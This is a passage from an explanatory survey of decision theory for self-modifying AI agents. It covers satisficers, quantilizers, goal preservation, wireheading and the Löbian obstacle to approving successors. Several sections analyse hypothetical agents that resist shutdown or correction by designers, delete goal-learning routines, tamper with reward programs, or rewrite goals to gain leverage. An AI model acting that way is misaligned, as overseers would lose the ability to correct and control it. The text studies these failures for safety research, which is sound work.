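Only the second reaches 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

The case depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit in advance to a strategy for the whole show, she would plan to refuse the first prize and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong replies that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer, at least here. The case also depends on her threshold being just out of reach. With a threshold of 8.5, she would have been satisfied without rewriting anything.

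Several readers use this last point to object to the post's title. A satisficer whose prospects already meet the threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, they argue, so it is odd to say that it wants to. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximizer would also meet the threshold. This supports only the weaker claim that the rule permits the agent either to stay as it is or to change. *Mild optimization* calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficing agent approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of others. The outcome may then depend on which proposal the search happens to produce first. A program that already ranks its candidates can take the top one as easily as a random one that passes.

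Designers could forbid the agent from becoming or building a maximizer. Armstrong thinks such a ban would be very hard to write, and two examples support him. One of his readers mentions a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which would be extremely dangerous even though it maximizes nothing. A ban on every device that pushes part of the world towards a target would cover even thermostats, leaving the agent with little it could build.

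Another approach is to give the goal an upper limit as well as a lower one. If only results between 8 and 11 paperclips count, a successor that makes as many as possible will overshoot, so the agent has a reason to reject it that an ordinary threshold would not provide. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a related idea, in which the agent tries to bring the expected values of several measures within a target range. But a target for expected utility alone would still allow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's lottery, which has an expected utility of exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the designers would need further tests to exclude it.

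*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that even agents that do not maximize, such as satisficers, can tend to keep their options open across many possible goals. It is enough that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choices in a suitable way. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that an agent can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off and two others by staying on. The three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six possible orders, and the agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. In four of the orders, it is equally likely to stay on or be switched off. In the other two, it always stays on. No order makes it more likely to be switched off than to stay on, because there are more ways to stay on.

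The result applies to most goals in a set, so it doesn't show that a particular satisficer will resist being switched off. Designers choose goals deliberately. A designer who gave the switched-off outcome a utility of 10 and set the threshold at 10 would get an agent that always allowed itself to be switched off.

### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

*Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposes a rule that gives unusual actions a low probability even when they score well. The agent picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions. Its designers choose a fraction q and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under γ reaches q, and draws one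 of these in proportion to its probability under γ.

If q is 0.01 and γ consists of 1,000 equally likely plans by human engineers, the agent ranks the plans, keeps the top ten and picks one at random. If q is 1, it imitates the engineers. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer limited to the actions in γ. If several actions tie at the cut-off, Turner and Tadepalli's version of the definition divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ.

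The attraction of the rule is a limit on harm that the designers forgot to include in the utility function. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes a. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Since the retained actions had a total probability of q, it multiplies each by at most 1/q:

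Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose one in a million engineers' plans would cause a disaster costing $1 billion, and the other plans have no hidden cost. Following a random engineer's plan has an expected cost of $1,000. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $100,000, and its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1 per cent. A maximizer has no comparable limit, and if a disastrous plan ranks first, it takes that plan with certainty. MIRI notes that quantilizing is the best available rule with this kind of guarantee.

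The same inequality explains why a quantilizer might not hand its work to a maximizer. If only one engineer in ten million would build a maximizer, the quantilizer does so on at most one occasion in 100,000, however high the expected utility. A satisficer has no such limit. But the protection depends on γ. If one engineer in a thousand would build a powerful optimizer, and all those plans were in the top 1 per cent, they would make up a tenth of the quantilizer's choices.

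Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. They ask where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its hidden harms. They also worry about q, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) argues that a quantilizer gains little over the model that supplies its base distribution, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. The post also objects to the amount of computation required. An agent that can only sample from γ needs about 100 samples to find one in the top 1 per cent, and about a million to find one in the top millionth.

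Jermyn's first objection goes a little too far, because a quantilizer would work well on a task where the top 1 per cent of human plans are much better than the average and no more dangerous. MIRI concedes that the method works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The inequality also limits how often a quantilizer picks rare good actions. If one plan in a million would save everyone from an asteroid, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000 attempts. No one has settled how to build a quantilizer either, and a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

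### What remains of the bound after several rounds

The factor of 100 applies to a single choice, while a self-modifying agent makes many. Suppose a disaster requires three successive actions, each ranked highest at its stage and each with a 1 in 100 chance of being taken by an engineer. Engineers would complete all three about one time in a million, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would complete them every time, because the highest-ranked action at each stage fills the whole of the top 1 per cent.

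In general, k separate choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by as much as (1/q)ᵏ. The designers can keep the overall factor at 100 by raising q, but the agent then selects less and less at each round:

| Rounds | Largest factor if q = 0.01 each time | q per round that keeps the factor at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.22 |
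| 10 | 10²⁰ | 0.63 |

By the tenth round, the agent would be choosing from the top 63 per cent of ordinary actions, which is close to imitating people.

The growth is slower when the rounds are independent. If each choice has a separate cost and the base distribution stays as safe as it was at the start, the total cost is still at most 100 times the total for γ. An agent that paints a different car each day might be in this position. Self-modification is the unfavourable case because the first choice changes the agent that makes the second. A successor with q = 0.001 has a factor of 1,000 for its own first choice, and a successor with a different base distribution may have no useful limit on its cost.

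The designers could apply the rule once to a plan covering all the rounds, which would restore the factor of 100 for the whole sequence. But they would then need a trustworthy distribution over entire plans, including each successor's actions, and the agent could not quantilize again when circumstances changed.

Sources disagree about whether a quantilizer would keep its own rule. According to *Mild optimization*, the key advantage of quantilizers is that they are less willing to become maximizers than to stay quantilizers. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizing would tile, since a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method in the agents it builds. Both can be right, depending on the base distribution γ. If engineers almost never build maximizers, the first successor is unlikely to be one. If half the successors they build are quantilizers and half are maximizers, and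 the maximizers have higher expected utility, the top 1 per cent will consist entirely of maximizers. Designers could exclude all successors from the base distribution except quantilizers with the same q and γ, but they would first need a reliable way to recognize such quantilizers. Armstrong saw the same difficulty in forbidding a satisficer to build a maximizer.

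## What does an agent do when it can rewrite its own goal?

A satisficer that builds a maximizer changes the decision rule but keeps the same utility function. An agent that can edit its program can usually edit that function too. The heating controller, for example, could change the lines that score room temperatures so that a cold house at 5 degrees gets a perfect score.

Whether the controller makes this change depends on whether it judges the result by its present formula, under which the cold rooms count against the change, or by the altered one, under which they are ideal. Telling an agent to "get a high score" does not specify which formula it should use.

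### The argument that an agent keeps its goal

Omohundro illustrates the usual argument that an agent will keep its goal with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning books, it refuses. The changed agent might pursue the new goal very successfully, but the current agent makes the decision, and it values books and predicts that the change would leave fewer of them. For the same reason, Omohundro expects agents to write out their goals explicitly, since a later rewrite could easily damage a goal that is only implicit in an algorithm.

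Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The agent can have this drive without feelings about its goal, because it only needs to predict what a change will do and score the prediction by its current goal.

He allows three exceptions. If a utility function refers to itself, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero, the agent's best plan is to change it. If the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third, more realistic exception arises when other agents can see the goal and react to it.

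Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, put the argument into mathematics. In his version a policy π takes the history h and returns two things, the next action a′ and the policy π′ that will choose after it. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

where ha′ is the history followed by the new action. To evaluate ha′, the agent averages over the observations that might come next. The formula adds the utility of the present step to the discounted value of everything the successor does, and it scores the successor's work with the present utility function u. Hibbard's agent, π*, always takes the action and successor with the highest value.

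He concludes in Proposition 4 that π* always names itself as its successor if the discount γ stays constant, nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and the agent switches only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If π* switched to a rival because the rival had a higher value, there would have to be at least one possible next observation after which the rival did better than π*. But after any observation π* picks the best available action and successor, so no rival can do better.

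The agent can still learn because, as Hibbard points out, it uses its record of observations to improve its predictions.

An agent that sees no difference between keeping its program and replacing it will keep it under Hibbard's rule, but only because the rule requires a strict improvement before any change. Everitt and colleagues observe that his result therefore holds even for agents that ignore how a modification will change their behaviour. Such agents could make a disastrous modification if ties were broken at random, so a useful theorem has to distinguish them from safe agents.

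### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action includes a choice of the policy or utility function that will be in force at the next step. An agent can work out the value Q of such an action in three ways:

- hedonistic: Q = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- ignorant: Q = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- realistic: Q = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, uₜ is the present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. V(h′, π) is the value of continuing from h′ if the agent keeps its present policy, and V(h′, πₜ₊₁) is the value if it follows the newly chosen one. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with uₜ, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step.

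One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It sends its moves as text and receives the board state and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with the constant 1.

Invented figures show how the three agents differ. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total. Suppose the agent's normal play scores 0.5 a step, or 5 in total. Once its utility is constant, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, and its arbitrary moves score 0.1 a step on the original measure, or 1 in total. The agent makes the same good move now whether or not it sends the command, and the new function affects its play from the next step on.

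| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to the constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Keeps |

The designers care about the original measure, so switching lowers the outcome's value to them from 5 to 1.4, whichever agent does it. Only the realistic agent uses the 1.4 in its calculation.

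Theorem 14 shows that no policy scores higher on the hedonistic agent's measure than one that always installs the constant function 1. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can total more than 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches that total whatever happens on the board. A chess program would gain more from switching if its original task were harder, and nothing if it already earned the full reward at every step.

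Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts which policy it will follow after changing its goal. The agent could foresee every terrible move it would make and still switch, because each of those moves will score 1 after the change.

After the switch, the agent is no longer interested in chess, but it may have an interest in its own survival. If being turned off would end the supply of points, it has up to 10 points to protect. Everitt and colleagues regard such a "survival agent" as the worst case and compare it to a much more intelligent computer virus. If the formula instead awards 1 for every future moment whether or not the machine is running, the agent loses nothing by being turned off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect.

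By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to which successor it chooses. If two policies differ only in the successor they choose at one step, the agent values them equally, because it assumes that its present policy will keep making the choices in both cases. The chess agent predicts 5 points after the command because it assumes it will continue to play well. It may or may not send the command, and if it does, it loses 3.6 of those points without having expected any loss.

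In a real machine, the ties would probably not last. The model separates an agent's actions in the world from its changes to itself, but a single action often does both. Suppose deleting the planning software would free some memory and improve the current move by 0.01 points. The ignorant agent would then value deleting the software at 5.01 and keeping it at 5, so it would prefer to delete it. Everitt and colleagues expect this kind of blindness in agents whose designers treated the machine as separate from the world it acts on.

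Theorem 16 is the positive result. If the first policy is optimal on the realistic measure, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimally as judged by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the first policy names a successor that plays perfectly except for a blunder after one rare reply by the opponent. The agent's belief gives every possible observation some positive probability. If the reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the blunder loses 2 points, the successor is worth 0.9 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0018 points less than the first policy would be. The agent could have avoided that loss by naming the first policy again, so its choice was not optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later choice of successor.

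Unlike Hibbard's proposition, this holds however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still change itself, for example by installing a faster program that plays the same moves, as long as it does no worse by the original measure. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent gets into, so a successor might play badly from positions that its own earlier moves rule out.

The theorem means designers don't need to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function to get the same protection. This is useful because a penalty that blocked every harmful change and no helpful one would be hard to write.

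### What the guarantee assumes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each modification will do. The second assumption is hard to meet even for the chess agent, which must recognize that a string of text changes its utility function. If the agent thinks an unfamiliar string has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the realistic calculation subtracts 0.036 points from the value of trying it. If its model of the world doesn't include that possibility, the calculation subtracts nothing, and the agent is ignorant in practice, whatever formula its designers gave it. Everitt and colleagues identify learning about these consequences as an important next step for the theory.

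The theorem also measures performance by the agent's first utility function, u₁, and assumes that u₁ captures what people want. A heating controller whose u₁ depends only on the hall thermometer will satisfy the theorem even if the bedrooms go cold, and it will reject any rewrite that would make it account for the bedrooms at the hall's expense.

The theorem also does not cover tampering with the agent's inputs. The chess agent's utility is the latest reward it received, and the reward comes from the chess program. If the agent can alter that program to always return 1, its current utility function gives this plan 10 points, against 5 for playing chess. A realistic agent would therefore alter the program, leaving its own utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of interference with evidence or reward "wireheading" and distinguish it from changes to the agent itself.

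Hibbard describes an earlier analysis by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who gave agents a "delusion box" that lets them choose what they observe. They argued that an agent would use the box whether it was seeking rewards, pursuing a goal defined by its observations, or trying to predict what it would see next. Omohundro's answer to the general problem is to define utility by what should happen in the world. This is hard to program because a machine has access to the world only through its observations.

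Hibbard suggests having the agent learn a model of its environment and defining utility by the state of that model. In one of his examples, the agent observes a switch and scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. The switch may change at random every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, false observations keep it from seeing the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

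Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this only by example and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. The incentive comes from the agent's need for new information, and he notes that the incentive disappears in a fully predictable environment once the agent has learned how everything works. The designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has built its model, and the description must match something in that model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" could match nothing, or the wrong person.

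### When other agents can see the goal

The chess agent's environment does not react to changes in its goal. Everitt and colleagues assume this explicitly, and Hibbard's condition that nothing can read the agent's program has a similar effect. But people and other machines may well react to such changes, and then changing its goal can help an agent achieve the old one.

Suppose a rival can destroy 6 of the 10 points that an agent expects to earn, and demands 3 points to leave it alone. The agent gives in, since losing 3 points is better than losing 6, and a rival that understands its goal can predict this. Now suppose the agent first rewrites its goal so that it would rather lose everything than give in, and lets the rival inspect the code. The rival can no longer gain anything by threatening it. If the rival drops the threat, the agent keeps all 10 points instead of 7, so the rewrite was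 the better choice under its original utility function. In Omohundro's version of this exception, the agent adds a desire to take revenge on anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, in order to deter attacks.

Haggstrom (2020) discusses such cases in an introduction to a paper written with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They argue that the theory needs careful scrutiny where an AI has to deal with other agents, and they consider an agent that changes its utility function to bargain, make a promise or resist blackmail. A promise works much like a threat of revenge, because a partner who can read the code has good reason to trust an agent that has made keeping its word part of its goal.

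These cases are consistent with the argument for keeping a goal, since the agent still decides by its present goal, but they show that the prediction "the agent will protect its goal" holds only in certain circumstances. The new goal may also outlast its purpose. An agent that has given itself a desire for revenge keeps it after the rival has gone, and unless it has built in a way to revert, its new goal gives it little reason to remove that desire. This could be worse for the designers than the original threat, because the agent may take revenge on them too.

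### The price of a stable goal

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Suppose the designers of the chess agent discover that they wanted it to teach beginners, and that rewarding wins has made it beat them as badly as it can. They offer it a new utility function. An agent that taught well would win less often and might earn 0.2 a step under the old function, or 2 points in total. The realistic agent values the change at 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 and keeping its present goal at 5, so it declines. It would also give up as much as 2.7 points to prevent the designers from making the change themselves.

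The theorem does not strictly cover that last step, because the model leaves out anyone who could alter the agent from outside. But an agent that predicts such an intervention will evaluate it as it would a change it made itself, and Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist. Research on corrigibility tries to resolve this conflict.

An agent that is supposed to learn its goal has a related problem. Suppose people want either fast games or instructive games, with equal probability, and asking them costs the agent one step without any score. Serving the right goal then earns 1 a step, and serving the wrong one earns nothing. The designers might start the agent with "fast games" as its utility function and add a routine that asks people and installs "instructive games" if that is what they say. Judged by the goal it has now, the agent gets

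- if it deletes the routine: 10
- if it asks: 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5

so it deletes the routine. Everitt and colleagues warn of this result for any design in which learning replaces the utility function, since a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

The designers can avoid this problem by making the uncertainty part of the goal. The utility function rewards whichever kind of game people want, and the agent assigns each kind a probability of one half. Without asking, the agent has an even chance of choosing the right kind, so it expects 5 points. If it asks, it expects 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It now keeps the routine, because an answer changes its beliefs but not its goal. Hibbard describes a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on its observations.

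The second design still relies on a fixed rule for interpreting answers. If the agent mistakes a polite "that's fine" for enthusiastic approval, it will learn the wrong goal and may stop asking once it is confident. As before, it may reject a correction to the rule based on its current utility function. Designers have to get this rule right from the start instead of the goal itself. That may be easier, which is useful, but it doesn't ensure that they can correct the agent later.

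Exploration can suffer in the same way. Designers often make a learning program try random actions occasionally to discover possibilities it would otherwise overlook. If one chess move in twenty is random and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, the routine lowers the agent's reward by an average of 0.02 points a step, or 0.2 in total. An agent that expected to learn something worth more than that would explore without the routine, but one that mistakenly expects to learn nothing will remove it and may never find out that its model of the world is wrong.

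### When the agent makes small mistakes

A perfect optimizer rejects a successor that is worse by 0.0018 points, but no practical agent could compare complicated programs so finely. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the guarantee when the agent is only nearly perfect. They keep the model of Everitt and colleagues and introduce four kinds of imperfection, each with a limit on its size:

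- An ε-optimizer may choose an action whose expected total utility is up to ε below the best.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent has probabilities for the next observation that are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

They calculate the most that each agent can lose from step t onwards, counted from that step. For the ε-optimizer with the ability to modify itself, this is

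min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially with t until the agent is losing everything there is to lose. For the ε-misaligned agent the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), which does not contain t. The limits for the other two don't contain it either. With γ = 0.9 and a possible total of 10 points, the largest losses are as follows:

| Imperfection | From step 1 | From step 10 | From step 30 | From step 45 |
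|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 a step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 a step | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A perfect optimizer with slightly wrong knowledge never picks a successor that it considers worse, so its successors are no more mistaken than it was. An ε-optimizer can pick a slightly worse successor, and discounting makes a large future loss look small. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2.1 points from step 30 onwards counts for only 2.1 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.1, when the agent evaluates it at step 1. The agent can therefore stay within its small margin of error while approving a successor with a much larger one.

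Tětek and colleagues use a simple case to show that the growth can happen. The agent has two actions, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and its utility function never changes. Each policy in a long series sets the next one as its successor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first 44 policies take the scoring action, and every later policy takes the other. The series earns 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁴) = 9.90 points, valued from the first step, which is within 0.1 of the maximum, so the first policy counts as an ε-optimizer. The agent never scores from step 45 on, although 10 points, valued from that step, are available.

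A fixed program could follow the same timetable, scoring for 44 steps and then stopping, without modifying itself. The contrast that Tětek and colleagues draw with agents that cannot modify themselves therefore depends on those agents staying within ε of the best at every step, as they would if the same planning software ran afresh each time. That is a natural way to build an agent. Self-modification removes the assurance that the planner that was accurate at the start is still making the decisions.

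Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. If the agent's margin of error is 1 per cent of the highest possible total, the limit allows a complete loss by step 8 when γ is 0.5, by step 45 when it is 0.9 and by step 460 when it is 0.99. Designers who care that little about later steps lose at most 1 per cent by their own measure. But they may have chosen γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computing time. In that case, people who depend on the agent at step 460 could suffer the full loss, and the agent would have given that loss little weight in its calculation at step 1.

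The limits apply to averages over what the agent might observe, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. Suppose, adapting another of the paper's examples, that the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving a warning at the first step, and that a possible successor behaves perfectly without the warning but earns nothing after it. The successor loses 9 points when the warning comes, or 0.09 on average, so an agent with a margin of 0.1 may accept it. A margin based on averages therefore protects least in rare emergencies, when designers most want the agent to be reliable.

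Setting ε to zero in the formula gives back Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues correct the theorem to say that it holds with probability 1, not in every possible history. The correction seems to make no difference in the model as both papers define it, because every observation has a positive probability, so no reachable history has a probability of zero.

An error can be large even if it doesn't grow. The limit for the ε-misaligned agent assumes that its utility function is nearly right in every situation, including ones nobody has thought of. If the function can be wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula allows a total loss from the first step. A utility function that relies on a thermometer in the hall could easily be that wrong about the bedrooms.

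Impatience can also do harm without getting worse. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, but its designers want 0.99. It can have either full marks for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and full marks forever. The agent values the first plan at 5.2 points and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the designers' discount factor, the first plan is worth 6.8 points and the second 93.2, so the agent loses 86 points in a single choice without modifying itself.

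Tětek and colleagues stress that they studied the worst case and that not every imperfect agent will decline this way. If an agent's errors were independent and as likely to help as to harm, later improvements might offset some of the damage, though an agent that had already replaced its planner with a poor one would have trouble making them. They suggest studying models with random errors instead of a strict limit. They also ask whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself, and warn that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

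In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) addresses a related problem, that a self-modelling agent's utility function can become inconsistent with its designers' original definition as the agent's resources grow. He proposes a self-modelling design that avoids this. Because ethical properties of AI systems are hard to prove, he also recommends estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. For an agent that modifies itself many times, that estimate has to cover all its successors.

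## Can an agent prove that its next version is safe?

A small margin of error can grow as each version of an agent chooses the next. An agent that acted only on valid proofs might stay reliable through any number of rewrites, because a proof has no margin of error. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examine this idea in their 2013 paper. Their agent has a goal, G, and takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve G or leave things as they were; otherwise it does nothing.

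One example uses two registers, each of which holds a number. The agent earns $20 if it fills them with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It earns nothing if it leaves them alone, and any other result costs $1,000. A guess would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time to break even, but the agent can prove with two lines of arithmetic that 2 and 6 work. As long as its axioms are true, it will never write 3 and 5, whose product is 15.

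### Approving a successor without predicting it

The agent could also leave the registers to a successor. Suppose a parent agent builds a faster child that follows the same rule. The child is useful only if the parent can approve how it chooses without knowing what it will choose. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than themselves.

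Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they could justifiably conclude that it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

The usual mathematics of expected utility does not cover how an agent should reason about a more capable successor. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), point to backward induction, the standard way to find an optimal policy. The agent works out the best action for every situation it could face at the last step, then for every situation at the step before, and so on back to the present. With ten possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion situations at the last step alone. The amount of computation is a problem, but the main one is that an agent able to do all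 this at the start would already be as capable as any of its successors, so the model cannot show how a less capable agent should judge a more capable one. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its original goal has the same limitation, because it assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly from the first step.

Fallenstein and Soares use proofs because a proof can establish something about a program without running it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but describes proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

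### Why a parent cannot trust its equal

The parent's argument would go as follows. The child writes a pair of numbers only if it has proved that the pair is right. Whatever the child proves is true. Therefore, whatever it writes will be right. The first step follows from the child's code, but the second is problematic.

Let T be the formal system, meaning the axioms and rules of inference, in which both agents write their proofs. The symbol □φ stands for "T proves φ". To approve the child, the parent needs to prove in T, for each claim φ that the child might act on,

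□φ → φ

or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". This seems harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes it. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955,

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves". T can establish that a proof of φ would be reliable only if T already proves φ. Let φ be the claim that 3 and 5 are a correct pair. If the parent could show in T that any proof of this claim would be trustworthy, then T would prove the claim, and the agent could write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000.

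The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any sentence φ and any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, logicians can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves L, and the two results together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if L is provable, so is φ. If T also includes the trust principle □φ → φ, it can prove that if L is provable, φ is true. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and φ follows.

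Ruling out the wrong pairs one at a time doesn't help. The parent can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, but to show that the child will not write 3 and 5, it would have to prove that T contains no proof that 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that T lacks this proof would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

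Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It affects successors that choose their actions by proof, as the parent does. If the child had instead added and multiplied each pair of numbers and written one that passed, the parent could have shown from the code that the result would be right. Such direct checks work much less well for the welfare of a city over thirty years, which a child cannot calculate before it acts.

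In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent that departs from its fallback policy only when it has a proof that justifies doing so. Before it installs a successor, the agent must prove two things. The first is that the successor's fallback would do at least as well as its own. This is a claim about the outside world, and it may be easy to prove if the fallback hasn't changed. The second is that the successor will never choose anything worse than the successor's own fallback, which requires the agent to trust the successor's proofs. If designers supplied that trust by adding an axiom to the agent's proof system stating that whatever the same system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the system could prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, and the proof requirement would no longer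 rule out any action.

### Each version needs a weaker system

A system cannot prove itself sound, but a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₀ be a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve a child that reasons in T₆, and the child can approve a successor that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is reasoning in T₀, and it cannot use the same argument to justify an eighth.

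Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. Designers could raise the limit of seven by starting at level one trillion, which would allow a rewrite every second for more than 30,000 years. The more serious problem is that every version can prove less than its parent could, so an agent that is supposed to improve can never approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. Two agents at the same level cannot approve each other either. To be confident that all these systems are consistent, the designers also have to believe an assumption beyond the standard axioms, though mathematicians usually make the same one when they prove the standard axioms consistent.

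Schmidhuber's Gödel machine meets the same obstacle when it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares also find a second problem, which comes from the requirement that a rewrite be strictly better than keeping the present program. If the machine keeps its program, it will go on adopting whatever it can prove to be an improvement. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so it might adopt the best possible plan by accident. The machine cannot rule this out without proving its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its program.

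This second argument may be too pessimistic about simple tasks. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a machine that found the best plan later by chance would have missed some rewards in the meantime, and a proof that counted those rewards might succeed. The argument is stronger when waiting loses no rewards.

### The button that no version presses

The Löbian obstacle can block a terrible change as well as good ones, so it is not purely a nuisance. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the same agent faces the same choice the next day.

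Suppose the agent fully trusts its future reasoning. It concludes that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Either way, its goal of having the button pressed will be met, so it need not press the button today. It reasons the same way every day and therefore never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Each version has a proof that the goal will succeed, but the proof relies on the next version's proof, so no version ever has to act. An agent that reasons with the standard axioms alone avoids this because it cannot complete the argument. Without a proof that doing nothing is good enough, it falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the standard axioms solve the paradox. Any attempt to remove the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox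 back.

One natural attempt replaces the finite chain of systems with an endless one, in which each system proves the next one sound. Such chains exist, but *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that every system in them proves something false. Suppose the agent on each day uses the next system in the chain, and leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Because each system proves the next one sound, every agent finds such a proof, and none of them presses the button. Every system therefore proves the false statement that an agent presses the button on some day.

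The systems can still be consistent, meaning free of contradiction, but they are true only of nonstandard models, which are number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the agent presses the button on a day numbered with one of these extra numbers, and that day never comes. Consistency is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent does what it promised.

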